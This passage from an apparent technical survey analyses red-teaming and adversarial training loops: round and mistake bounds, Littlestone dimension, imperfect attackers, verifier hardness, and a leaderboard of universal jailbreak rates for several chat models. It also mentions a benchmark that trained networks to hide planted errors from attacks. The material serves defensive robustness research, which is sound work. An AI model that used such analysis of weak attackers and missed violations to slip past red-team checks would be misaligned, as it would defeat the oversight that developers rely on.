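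For some convex problems, the number of rounds also does not depend on the number of parameters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a method that Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor published in 2015. It takes one gradient step to improve the attack, re-solves against that single attack, and repeats. To get within ε of satisfying the constraints, it needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor for accuracy on the objective. The method closely resembles adversarial training, but two of its requirements fail for neural networks. First, the violation has to be convex in the model and concave in the attack, so that gradient ascent on the attack can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. Second, the method returns the average of all the candidates it has tried, which is sensible with convex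 constraints but risky with network weights.

Where these better bounds apply, they lower the count in the last row of the table from a number with a billion digits to five billion rounds, which is still more than any developer will run.

### Loops that finished in twenty rounds

In practice the method needs far fewer rounds than its bound allows. Mutapcic and Boyd report "a few tens of steps" as typical. Kuhn and colleagues restate the exponential bound in their survey, but note that the method often gets close to the best solution within very few iterations.

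The most instructive original example is an array of 40 antennas that should receive a signal from one direction and reject signals from elsewhere. The designer chooses a complex weight for each antenna, 80 real numbers in all, and the attacker may shift every antenna by up to 0.03 wavelengths along each axis. With a nearly exact attacker and a tolerance of 0.0001, the loop had a very good design after 10 rounds and finished after 20. Even if RG/τ had been as low as 10, the spacing bound on the number of rounds would have had 106 digits.

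The example also shows that a robust design can perform much worse under ideal conditions. With every antenna exactly in place, the original design let through unwanted signals at no more than 0.0026 of the strength of the wanted one, compared with 0.205 for the robust design. But the original design was extremely sensitive to small shifts, while the robust design's figure rose only to 0.212 in the worst case.

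In a second example, the loop found a force that moves two masses on springs to a target position, despite uncertainty about the masses, springs and damping. It took six rounds, but the attacker checked only the 64 combinations of their extreme values, so it could have missed the worst one.

These counts make the method look slightly better than it would be for red teaming, because one round can add many attacks. The antenna problem has a separate constraint for each of more than 300 directions, and each round adds the worst case for every violated constraint. Twenty rounds could therefore have added several thousand attacks. Re-solving also took little computation. In a third example, with 50 variables, starting each solve from the previous solution reduced the total work over 20 rounds from 622 solver steps to 124.

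Neural networks offer no such advantages, and the loop can take many iterations even when the network is small and the final check is exact. Clement and colleagues trained small networks as safety certificates for vehicles and other controlled systems. Such a network assigns a number to each possible state and certifies the states whose number is zero or less. Every certified state must be safe and lead only to another certified state. An earlier training loop searched for violations of this rule only near its current position, so it could miss violations elsewhere. An exact verifier would then find them, and training would start again. Clement and colleagues note that this cycle can repeat over many iterations. They designed their own loop to improve on it. Their loop trains on the violations it finds and calls the verifier only after several searches in a row have found none.

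Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, tested how much the quality of the attack matters when repairing networks, including ones that read handwritten digits and ones that avoid aircraft collisions. One version of the loop used the worst violation in each round, and the other used the first violation the verifier found. Using the worst violation took fewer rounds more often than not, but finding it took so much longer that the other version usually finished sooner on the larger networks. Most repairs succeeded with either version, although Boetius and colleagues also proved that a loop that accepts any violation may never end.

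### Conditions under which the loop can run for ever

That proof uses a model with one parameter θ, which must satisfy θ ≥ u for every u between 0 and 1. The developer wants θ as small as possible, so the right answer is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the attacker returns u = 1/6, and the developer raises θ to 1/6. The next attacks are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and the sequence continues towards 1/2 without reaching it. θ therefore stays below 1/2, even though every attack is a real violation and every patch fixes it. The loop never ends because the tolerance is zero, which lets the attacker return ever smaller violations. With a tolerance of 0.1, an attacker who is perfect in the sense used here must return a violation above 0.1 as long as one exists. Each patch then raises θ by more than 0.1, so the loop ends after at most nine patches. If the attacker returns the worst violation, u = 1, one patch is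 enough.

With zero tolerance, the loop still ends if the attacks come from a finite list, because a patched attack can't succeed again and the list eventually runs out. Boetius and colleagues used this to prove that the loop ends for linear models when the attack set is a box or a similar flat-sided shape and the attacker returns the worst violation. The worst attack is then always a corner, as it was for the square in the linear-classifier example. Prompts of limited length also form a finite list, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and a limit of 100 pieces per prompt, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries.

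Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends for neural networks with a bounded attack set. This is consistent with Mutapcic and Boyd, because the open question allows weights of any size and requires zero violation, while the spacing argument assumes bounded weights and a positive tolerance. If a developer accepts those two limits and can carry out step 1, the loop is guaranteed to end for networks too. But the Lipschitz constant G of a deep network can be enormous, because a change in an early layer is multiplied by all the later ones.

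A judge that returns only 0 or 1 can remove the guarantee. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the attack u succeeds, with a violation of 1, only against the model with θ = u. The loop can try θ = 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Each candidate fails, and each attack rules out only that candidate, so the loop never ends. Even a tolerance of 0.5 doesn't help, because the violation jumps from 0 to 1 between models that are arbitrarily close, so no finite G exists. Measuring the chance of a bad verdict over randomly sampled responses avoids the jump, since that chance changes gradually as the weights change.

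There may also be no model that satisfies every constraint. Take the threshold filter from the first section and swap the two scores, so that one harmful message scores 30 and one harmless message scores 32. Blocking the harmful message now requires a threshold t < 30, and letting the harmless one through requires t ≥ 32. A developer who keeps both constraints discovers the contradiction after two attacks and can then improve the scoring. One who moves the threshold to fix only the latest violation will move it back and forth indefinitely. With a neural network, even a developer who keeps every constraint has a problem when training fails to satisfy them all, because the failure may mean that no such model exists or only that the optimizer did not find it.

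The loop also runs forever if a good model exists but patches keep undoing earlier ones. Suppose the harmful message again scores 32 and the harmless one 30, so t = 31 works. The developer sets t to 25 whenever a harmful message gets through and to 50 whenever the filter blocks a harmless one. At 25 the filter blocks the harmless message, at 50 it lets the harmful one through, and the developer never tries 31. In terms of the proof, the later candidate no longer satisfies the old constraint, so the loop can return to candidates that have already failed.

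*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes this happening to real networks. The project planted known errors in neural networks to test verification software, and used adversarial training to hide them from ordinary attacks. Training on each new perturbation often made the network fail on others, including some from earlier passes, and the training struggled to converge. Keeping the errors and hiding them from attacks were conflicting goals by design, so this case is harsher than most. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes a safeguard against such relapses, in a loop where an AI agent repairs software that checks computer networks. The loop reruns all past test cases after every edit, so a fix for one feature can't break another unnoticed. The section on patching covers how to get the same protection when the patch is a training run, and when it is safe to drop old cases.

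Finally, the attack set may grow while the loop is running. For example, a chat model that gains a browser becomes open to attacks through web pages. In the earlier example with the requirement θ ≥ u, the attack set might run from 0 to 1 at launch and extend by 1 with each new ability. Even if a perfect attacker finds the worst case at once and the developer fixes it at once, each new ability requires another patch. Boetius and colleagues constructed a related failure in which the attack set is unbounded from the start. In their two-parameter network, the worst attacks and the repaired parameters can both go to infinity, even though every patch satisfies all the earlier constraints.

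The spacing argument can still hold when the attack set grows. Its bound doesn't depend on the attack set, so as long as the same R and G cover the new attacks and the developer keeps the old constraints, the total number of patches over the product's life stays below the same bound. But the loop may end because no model satisfies all the constraints. If θ can't exceed 10 in the last example, the developer can keep up until the attack set reaches 10, and the next ability leaves no setting that meets the requirement.

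## How many successful attacks a learner can suffer

A mistake bound limits how many successful attacks a learner can suffer, whereas the spacing bound counts how many different models fit into a ball. The learner is the rule that turns the attacks found so far into the next model. Each successful attack rules out some of the models the learner could still choose, so under the right conditions only a limited number of attacks can succeed.

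Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, derived limits on the number of successful attacks against a learner that does not know the attack set. Most training methods assume a particular attack set, such as small changes to each pixel. This learner sees only the attacks that an attacker sends it, so the same method applies to a set that nobody can write down, such as all images that look the same to a person as the original.

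### Mistakes that an adversary can force

The limits come from a game that Nick Littlestone studied in the 1980s. Each turn, an adversary presents an input, the learner labels it, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The adversary may choose the correct label after seeing the learner's answer, as long as at least one model in the class agrees with every label revealed so far. The Littlestone dimension of the class, written M below, is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

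In the threshold filter example, scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and there are 1,024 possible thresholds, from 0 to 1,023. The adversary presents a message that scores 512, which half of the thresholds block and half let through. The adversary then declares the message harmless if the learner blocked it and harmful if the learner let it through, so the learner is wrong either way and 512 thresholds remain. The adversary can repeat this with the middle of the remaining range and force ten mistakes in all, after which only one threshold is left. A learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining thresholds never makes more than ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those thresholds, so M = 10.

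If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary never runs out of middle points and M is infinite. The search in the first section ended after four queries only because the two critical messages had fixed scores, 30 and 32, which left a gap for the threshold. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) attributes the infinite count to the adversary's unlimited precision. If the adversary's precision is limited to τ and the threshold lies between 0 and B, it can force at most log(B/τ) − 1 mistakes. With base-2 logarithms, B = 100 and τ = 1, it can force at most five.

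A class can be learned from random examples exactly when a different measure, its VC dimension, is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs, fixed in advance, that the models in the class can label in every possible way. For any single message, some threshold blocks it and another lets it through, but no threshold blocks the lower-scoring of two messages and lets the higher-scoring one through. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1, even on the real line. Random messages are enough to learn a real-valued threshold approximately, but an adversary who chooses each message after seeing the learner's previous answer can keep the learner wrong forever.

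For other classes, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm replaces the majority vote. It keeps every model that agrees with the labels so far, splits them by their answer to the new input, and gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining models by at least one, because the two groups cannot both have the full dimension M. If they did, an adversary could present this input first and then force M more mistakes whichever label it revealed, for a total of M + 1, which contradicts the definition of M.

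For a finite class, M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, as Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*. Networks stored on a computer form a finite class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so no adversary can force more than 16 billion mistakes on the best learner. This bound doesn't require convexity, unlike the centre-of-gravity method's bound of five billion rounds, but it is no more useful for planning.

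M can also be small for a very large class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, give an example that fits a simple filter. Suppose a program can detect 100 features in a message, and a message is harmful if it has any feature on some unknown list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The learner starts with all 100 features on its own list, so the only mistake it can make is to block a harmless message. After each mistake, it removes all of that message's features from its list, because a harmless message has no harmful features. Each mistake removes at least one feature, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes.

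### Learning from a perfect attacker

Montasser and colleagues first give the learner a perfect attack oracle, which checks a model on one labelled example at a time and returns an attack whenever one exists. They also assume that the problem is realizable, so some model in the class is right on every allowed attack. Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

1. Draw m labelled examples at random, and start with a learner that changes its model only after a mistake.
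2. Go through the examples in order, and query the oracle about the current model on each one.
3. If the oracle returns an attack, give it to the learner with the label of the original example, and carry on with the new model.
4. If any attack succeeded during the pass, make another pass. Stop after a pass in which none did.

Every successful attack is a mistake in Littlestone's game, because the robust model agrees with all the labels. With an optimal learner there are at most M of them. At most M passes contain a successful attack, and one more pass confirms the result, so the algorithm makes at most m(M + 1) queries. (The paper's figure, mM, omits the final pass.)

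The final model is then robust on all m training examples. To show that it is also robust on new ones, the proof uses the fact that the learner changes only after mistakes. Running the algorithm on just the examples that produced successful attacks, at most M of them, would give the same final model. The other examples therefore act much like a fresh test, and the model passed it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model is vulnerable on no more than a share ε of new examples if

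$$m = 2M+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(M\ln 4+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

For M = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 28,500 examples and up to 2.9 million queries. A more complicated algorithm in the same paper needs less data for classes such as linear classifiers, where M is much larger than the VC dimension. The number of examples it needs depends only on the VC dimension and a related quantity, not on M, but the number of queries can grow exponentially with the same two quantities.

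The guarantee covers every attacker that stays within the attack set, including attackers nobody has built yet. But it holds only on average over examples from the same source as the training data. An attacker who can choose the starting example can pick one from the remaining 1%. Anyone can choose what to ask a chat model, so its developer would need a stronger guarantee.

The learner doesn't need to know U, but whoever builds the perfect oracle does. A developer with perfect oracles for several attack sets can get a perfect oracle for the union of those sets by querying each oracle in turn.

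### Why the Littlestone dimension has to be finite

If a learner can discover the attack set only through a perfect attack oracle, it can robustly learn a class exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite. The CycleRobust algorithm shows that a finite dimension is sufficient. Montasser and colleagues show that it is also necessary by constructing a problem where more ordinary data does not help.

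Applied to the filter, the construction has two original messages, a harmless one with the lowest score and a harmful one with the highest. The attacker can rewrite the harmless message to reach any score up to a secret threshold, and the harmful one to reach any score above it. A filter with any other threshold fails on at least one of the two messages. The developer knows both messages and can learn the secret threshold only from the attacker's answers. Each answer is the misclassified input nearest the original message. On average, an answer leaves at least a quarter of the candidate thresholds possible, so with n thresholds any learner needs at least ½ log₂(n − 1) queries in the worst case. For 1,024 thresholds that is about 5, half of the 10 mistakes that the best learner may have to make.

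For thresholds on the real line, n and the number of queries are both unbounded. Linear classifiers include these thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite too. The ellipsoid method in an earlier section could still handle linear classifiers because its bound assumed that some solution can be written in a limited number of bits.

For other classes the lower bound is much weaker, because it depends on the number of thresholds the class contains, which may be only about log₂ M. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of one million, the bound guarantees only about two queries. Whether M is the right count for every class was an open question in 2021. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves a lower bound proportional to a restricted version of the Littlestone dimension, for learners that query an oracle about an input's neighbourhood.

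### A live attacker who sometimes misses

Real attackers miss some of the attacks that exist, so Montasser and colleagues also consider a deployed model under attack. Ordinary examples arrive at random, and an attacker who knows the current model alters each one within the attack set. The learner sees only the altered input and labels it, then finds out the correct label and updates if its own label was wrong.

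The total number of successful attacks is again at most M, whatever the attack set and however skilful the attacker, because every success is a mistake in Littlestone's game, where the adversary is already as strong as possible. The limit still holds if the attacker misses attacks, changes methods or hands over to someone else. New kinds of attack don't raise it either, provided that some model in the class resists them all. Knowing the source of ordinary examples perfectly doesn't help the learner much. In the construction with two messages, an attacker can still succeed about five times against any learner when there are 1,024 thresholds.

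This bound limits how many attacks succeed, but not when they do. If M is 10 and nine attacks have succeeded, the tenth success may come tomorrow or in three years, and a long period without one doesn't rule it out. These attacks are also on a live system, so each success does damage before the learner can use it to improve.

The developer must also notice each success, label it correctly and update the model before the next one. Montasser and colleagues suggest this is realistic when developers can recognize attacks in hindsight and the model runs in the cloud. The learner learns nothing from an attack that nobody notices, and the attacker can repeat it without limit. If a thousand people use a newly discovered attack in the week before the patch, all thousand succeed, whereas the theory assumes an update after the first success.

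### Surviving enough attacks before release

A developer who does not want to learn from live attacks can use an imperfect attacker before release. The method is to draw a fresh example, let the attacker try the current model on it, and update the model if the attack succeeds. The search ends when one model has survived

$$k=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

attacks in a row. With probability at least 1 − δ, the same attacker then succeeds on at most a share ε of future examples. This requires that some model in the class resists the attacker completely.

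For M = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the required run is ln(100/0.05)/0.01, or about 760 attacks. A model that loses to this attacker more than 1% of the time has a chance below 0.99⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.0005, of surviving 760 independent attempts. The learner can go through at most 101 models, the initial one and one after each of 100 mistakes, so the chance that any bad model among them survives a full run is at most 101 × 0.99⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 0.049, just under 5%. The pseudocode in Montasser and colleagues' paper also uses M in this formula, although the proof counts M + 1 models, but the difference doesn't matter at these values.

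Testing a single model chosen in advance would take only about 300 attacks at the same error rate and confidence. The other 460 are needed because the procedure may try up to 101 models and stops at the first that looks good. The required run grows slowly with M. Even for the bound of 16 billion from the network example, it is only about 2,650 attacks. The number of possible restarts is a bigger problem. With M = 100, the total is at most about 77,000 attacks, but with M = 16 billion it could reach 4 × 10¹³.

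These attacks need to be independent and use fresh examples from the intended source. Running 760 variations of one request would show only that the model resists attacks on that request.

The guarantee also applies only to the attacker used. Montasser and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker may have a much higher success rate against the same model. In the extreme case, the attacker returns every example unchanged, and passing shows only that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. However many attacks a model survives, they give no information about kinds of input the attacker never tries.

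Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that the same rule gives a much stronger guarantee with a perfect attacker: the surviving model is robust to the whole attack set on all but a share ε of new examples. In the example, this takes at most about 77,000 queries, far fewer than CycleRobust's 2.9 million, though it may need more fresh examples. Because the procedure is the same in both cases, the strength of the guarantee after 760 survived attacks depends only on the attacker.

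### When no available model resists every attack

All three results assume a realizable problem. Without that assumption, the number of successful attacks may have no limit. For example, an attacker can succeed every time by choosing whichever of the two contradictory messages from the last section the current filter mishandles.

When the attacker is perfect, Montasser and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that does not require realizability. If the best single model is vulnerable on a share p of examples, a weighted vote among many models is vulnerable on at most 2p + ε, so 5% becomes at most 10% plus ε. Another of their algorithms removes the factor of two, but it tries every subset of the training examples to find the largest one on which full robustness is possible, and 300 examples have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. They left the unrealizable case open for imperfect attackers.

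*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) has since extended the theory to unrealizable problems in which the adversary also chooses the original examples, so they need not come from a fixed source. The learner knows the attack set, sees the altered input, answers, and then learns the original and its label. The appropriate measure is a variant of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for which original examples the adversary can make look alike. If the problem is realizable, this variant is exactly the number of mistakes that the adversary can force the best learner to make.

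In the non-realizable case, the learner's expected mistakes over T attempts exceed those of the best fixed model by at most a constant times √(T D log T), where D is the new dimension. For D = 10 and a constant of 1, this limit is about 960 extra mistakes in 10,000 attempts and about 11,800 in a million. The limit per attempt falls from nearly 10% to just over 1%, but the total keeps growing, so a developer can no longer expect successful attacks to stop.

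### Learners that exist only on paper

The bound of M mistakes also assumes an optimal learner, such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm. That algorithm would have to track every network consistent with past attacks and compute the Littlestone dimension of groups of these networks, which nobody can do when the networks are large. Montasser and colleagues concede their methods are "perhaps not easily implementable". They knew of no formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training produces a model that resists future attacks, even from the attacker used in training.

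Fitting all the attacks found so far does not guarantee the bound. Suppose a developer starts the 1,024-threshold filter at one end of its range and fixes each attack with the smallest change that works. The attacker can make the threshold move one step at a time, so reaching the right threshold may take 1,023 attacks instead of 10, even though every intermediate filter is correct on all past attacks. Montasser and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that a learner whose training procedure merely fits its data may need as many oracle queries as there are allowed attacks on an example, even when the VC dimension is 1. Fine-tuning a language model just enough to stop the latest attack resembles these small steps more than the majority vote, although nobody has measured how closely.

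Another difficulty is that the optimal learner may give answers that match no single model in the class, while a developer who retrains a fixed architecture has to release a member of the class. Braverman and colleagues show how many more failures this requirement can cause. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 phrases is harmful, and each available filter blocks exactly one phrase. The Littlestone dimension is 1, because a learner that may block nothing finds the harmful phrase after one mistake. But a learner that has to release one of the 1,000 filters can suffer 999 failures. Each time, the adversary points out that the blocked phrase was harmless and never reveals the harmful phrase that the filter let through.

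The count falls sharply if the attacker doesn't choose the least helpful counterexamples. In the same example, a wrong filter makes two errors: it blocks a harmless phrase and fails to block the harmful one. An attacker that reports one of these errors at random each time reveals the harmful phrase after two reports on average. Braverman and colleagues prove that for any finite class, a learner restricted to models in the class needs, in expectation, at most a number of rounds proportional to M. The bound holds if the attacker chooses each counterexample by a rule that the learner knows and that treats the current model and the correct one interchangeably. Random choice qualifies, as does reporting the simplest error first according to a fixed order. An outside attacker won't follow such a rule, but a developer could impose one on an internal red team.

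A successful attack on a chat model shows that a response was wrong, but not which response would have been right. Braverman and colleagues find that, with k possible labels, this can multiply the number of rounds by about k log k. That factor hardly matters if the only labels are "refuse" and "answer", but it makes the bound useless if every possible text counts as a separate label.

### Attackers that change after release

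The survival rule lets the attacker inspect the model and tailor each attack to it, but not learn from one attempt to the next. Human red teamers do learn this way, and so does an attacker model such as GPT-Red during training. If the attacker has improved since the test, the 760 survived attacks came from a different attacker, and the 1% figure no longer holds. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible for adaptive attackers, or for a whole family of attackers, such as all gradient-based ones.

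The bound for live attacks does cover attackers that adapt, so a developer can keep updating the model after release and count the mistakes from before and after release towards a single total. With M = 100 and 60 successful attacks before release, at most 40 can follow, provided that the same optimal learner keeps running and the developer catches every successful attack.

Ashkezari also considers a learner that isn't told the true attack set but has a finite list of candidates. It runs one learner for each candidate and follows the majority, dropping those that make mistakes and restarting with the full list when none are left. If the problem is realizable for the true attack set, the learner makes at most (D + 1) log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidates and D is the dimension for the true set. For D = 10 and N = 1,024, the bound is 110 mistakes. This can help when the ordinary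 Littlestone dimension is infinite, since D may still be finite. For example, if an attacker can turn any message into any other, only a filter that treats all messages alike can be robust, and a single mistake shows whether it should block them all or let them all through. Ashkezari leaves open what is possible when the learner has no list of candidates and can only query an attacker.

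## What missed attacks and false alarms do to the guarantee

The strongest guarantees so far assume a perfect attacker, which developers almost never have. They also rely on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and the judge makes errors.

### Why perfect attackers are rare

A perfect attacker for neural networks would have to solve a computationally hard problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and proves that deciding whether such a network has an input that breaks a given requirement is NP-complete. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows one.

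The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can compute max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if at least one of its three parts is true. A network with one such unit per clause can add up the failures, and an input with a total of zero solves the puzzle. (Further units rule out values between 0 and 1, since setting every value to one half would also give a total of zero.) The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to search. Checking a proposed attack is always easy, since it takes one run of the network.

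Linear classifiers can be hard to attack too, if the attack set is complicated. An earlier section built the attacker for a linear classifier from a perturbation oracle, which decides whether a point belongs to U(x), the set of allowed alterations of an example x. Montasser and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose we have a fast procedure that answers only yes or no when asked whether a given linear classifier gets every point of U(x) right. To find out whether a point z belongs to U(x), we look for a linear classifier that answers +1 on all of U(x) and −1 on z. If U(x) is convex, such a classifier exists exactly when z lies outside U(x). The ellipsoid method searches for one, using the yes-or-no procedure to test each candidate. This gives an efficient perturbation oracle, accurate to within any distance we choose. So if an attack set has no efficient approximate perturbation oracle,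 nobody can efficiently compute even whether a given linear classifier is robust to it.

The problem gets harder for classifiers only slightly more complex than linear ones. Montasser and colleagues cite a proof about classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial. These are easy to fit to ordinary data, but finding one that also resists small changes to each coordinate is intractable unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

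Software can search some networks exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered verification tools in a competition with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A verifier that runs out of time returns no verdict, so a timeout is easy to distinguish from a clean result. But a verifier needs a formal requirement to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes standard file formats for the network and its specification. A chat model's requirement has no such specification, because it depends on how a judge reads sampled text. If the judge is also a language model, an exact verifier would have to check both models together on every possible prompt.

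### Valid cuts and invalid stops

Even a weak attacker can supply valid cuts, because each success it reports can be checked. Running the model on the input u shows whether f(θ, u) exceeds the tolerance τ. If it does, the constraint from u is a valid cut, which removes the current θ and no compliant model. This holds however the attacker found u, and whether or not a worse input exists.

The round bound still holds however weak the attacker is, because its proof uses only found violations above τ. The loop makes at most (2RG/τ + 1)ⁿ patches. Smaller violations may cut away less, so the loop may take more rounds within that bound, as Boetius and colleagues often found when they used the first violation instead of the worst.

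Genuine attacks are also enough to show that no setting meets the requirement or, if step 1 of the loop finds the best available setting, that no compliant model scores better.

An attacker that misses attacks can return "none found" when violations remain. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that an approximate attacker underestimates the worst violation V, which can end the loop prematurely. If the attacker has an effort setting, such as the number of restarts, they suggest using the maximum for the final check. A missed attack matters most in that check because the released model will still be vulnerable to it. If the attacker misses the worst input in an earlier round but finds another, the loop continues and may find the missed one later.

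The final repair can fail for the same reason. In an earlier example, an engineer found a remaining violation of 0.1 and removed it by moving a tenth of the way towards a cautious setting with V = −0.9. Suppose her attacker had missed a violation of 0.3. The same move then guarantees only that the violation is at most 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the repaired design may still break the requirement. To guarantee that it doesn't, she would need to move a quarter of the way.

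In *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016) found the same asymmetry in a loop for convex problems that needs less computation because it replaces the full re-solve in step 1 with a single gradient step. The loop ends with either a nearly compliant setting or a proof that no compliant setting exists. The proof holds even if the attacks are weak, as long as they come from the attack set, but the claim of near-compliance holds only if each attack comes within a known distance of the worst one.

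### How wrong a clean result can be

The size of the possible error depends on the type of weakness the attacker has. The table assumes the loop stops once the attacker finds no violation above τ.

| Weakness of the attacker | What is true at the stop | Example with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls short of the worst violation by at most e | V ≤ τ + e | e = 0.05 gives V ≤ 0.15 |
| Finds at least a fraction a of the worst violation | V ≤ τ/a | a = 0.5 gives V ≤ 0.2 |
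| Finds an existing violation with probability p per independent run | V has no upper limit, but k clean runs had probability (1 − p)ᵏ if a violation existed | p = 0.1 and 30 runs give 4% |

An additive error e can come from checking a grid. If u lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker tries 101 evenly spaced values, one of them lies within 0.005 of the worst value. If f also changes by at most 5 per unit of u, then e = 0.025. A developer who knows e can allow for it in advance. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan divide the total permitted violation between the attacker's error and the stopping rule. If the permitted violation is 0.10 and the attacker is accurate to within 0.04, the loop should stop once the measured violation is at most 0.06.

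If an attacker's error is fractional, finding no violation proves that none exists. For example, an attacker that always finds a violation at least a tenth as large as the worst one will find something whenever there is a violation. Mutapcic and Boyd proved a similar guarantee for the attacker in their antenna problem, which checked 36 phases of the signal. The true worst signal strength is at most 0.76% above the largest value it found, so the robust design's worst-case figure of 0.212 could be at most about 0.214.

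*Project and Forget* (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020) generalized the fractional case to convex problems with very many linear constraints. Its algorithm converges to the best feasible point even if the oracle never returns the most violated constraint. The returned constraint only has to be violated by at least some distance that grows with the candidate's distance from the feasible set, such as a tenth of it. Sonthalia and Gilbert used the algorithm on a clustering problem with more than 130,000 items, for which earlier methods would have needed over 10¹⁵ constraints.

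These two error models require a proof that the attacker comes close to finding the whole violation, and such proofs are seldom available for attacks on neural networks. Both models are also useless when the judge returns only 0 or 1, because the attacker then finds either the whole violation or none of it. The third model, in which the attacker succeeds with probability p, fits red teaming better.

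If a candidate has a violation that each independent run finds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that 30 runs all miss it is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%. If p is 0.001, it takes about 3,000 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A loop that may try many flawed candidates needs more runs on each. With 101 of them, as in the last section's example, and p = 0.1, it needs about 73 clean runs per candidate to keep the total chance of a wrong stop below 5%. The chance that a violation remains after clean runs also depends on how likely it was beforehand. A developer who was 90% sure that a violation with p = 0.1 existed should still be about 28% sure after 30 clean runs.

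But nobody knows p, which depends on both the attacker and the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much p varies. The team, at the research organization FAR.AI, tested each model on 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques, plus 500 combinations put together by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

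| Model (July 2026) | Random combinations that were universal | Expert combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak would take about 165 draws from the random combinations, compared with five from the expert's list. For the two models with no failures, 1,000 random draws without a universal jailbreak make it unlikely that more than 0.3% of the random combinations are universal. That bound covers only this pool of combinations, and Timm and colleagues left out attackers that adapt to the model's responses. They expect such attackers to do better against the most robust models.

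p also tends to fall with each round of the loop, because the attacker finds the easy violations first and the developer removes them. Thirty searches in a row that find nothing may therefore be weak evidence in the tenth round, even if they would have been convincing in the first.

Sonthalia and Gilbert proved that with a random oracle, the algorithm converges to the best feasible point with probability 1 if every constraint has at least some fixed positive chance of appearing in each query. But this guarantee applies to an endless run and gives no stopping time. It also fails if some constraint has no chance of appearing, as with a biased attacker, which the next section covers.

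### Two tests with approximate attackers

Mutapcic and Boyd tested their loop with a deliberately crude attacker, a general-purpose optimizer set to a relative accuracy of 10%. The problem had 50 variables and 100 constraints, with coefficients uncertain by about 5%. A formula gives the exact worst case for each constraint, so they could compare the attacker's estimates with the true values.

Over 20 rounds, the worst violation shrank faster with the exact attacker, and the loop collected more constraints per round because that attacker caught every violated one. The loop still made progress with the crude attacker, but more slowly, as the fractional model predicts. An attacker that always finds a violation at least 90% as large as the worst one raises the final limit from τ to τ/0.9, an increase of 11%.

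However, the problem was easy for a crude search because, for each constraint, the attacker had to maximize a linear function over a ball. Such a function has a single peak, so an optimizer that stops early is still close to the maximum. The loss of a neural network can have many peaks, and a search that stops at a low one may have found only a small fraction of the worst violation, or no violation at all.

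Mutapcic and Boyd also checked the attacker from their problem with two masses on springs, which had tried only the 64 combinations of extreme values of six uncertain quantities. They ran local searches from those combinations and tried 100,000 random values of the quantities, and found nothing worse. They concluded that the attacker was very likely exact but did not claim to have shown it. Under the third error model, the random check gives 95% confidence that worse values fill less than about 0.003% of the allowed region. In six dimensions, a box of that volume can still cover 17% of the range of every quantity, and with more dimensions it can cover most of each range.

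### The judge is part of the oracle

So far, we have assumed that every attack the attacker reports is a real violation. This is easy to ensure for a classifier with known labels, but with a chat model, someone has to read the response and judge whether it is a violation. In an automated loop, another language model usually does this. The oracle is then the attacker and the judge together, and it can miss real violations or report false ones.

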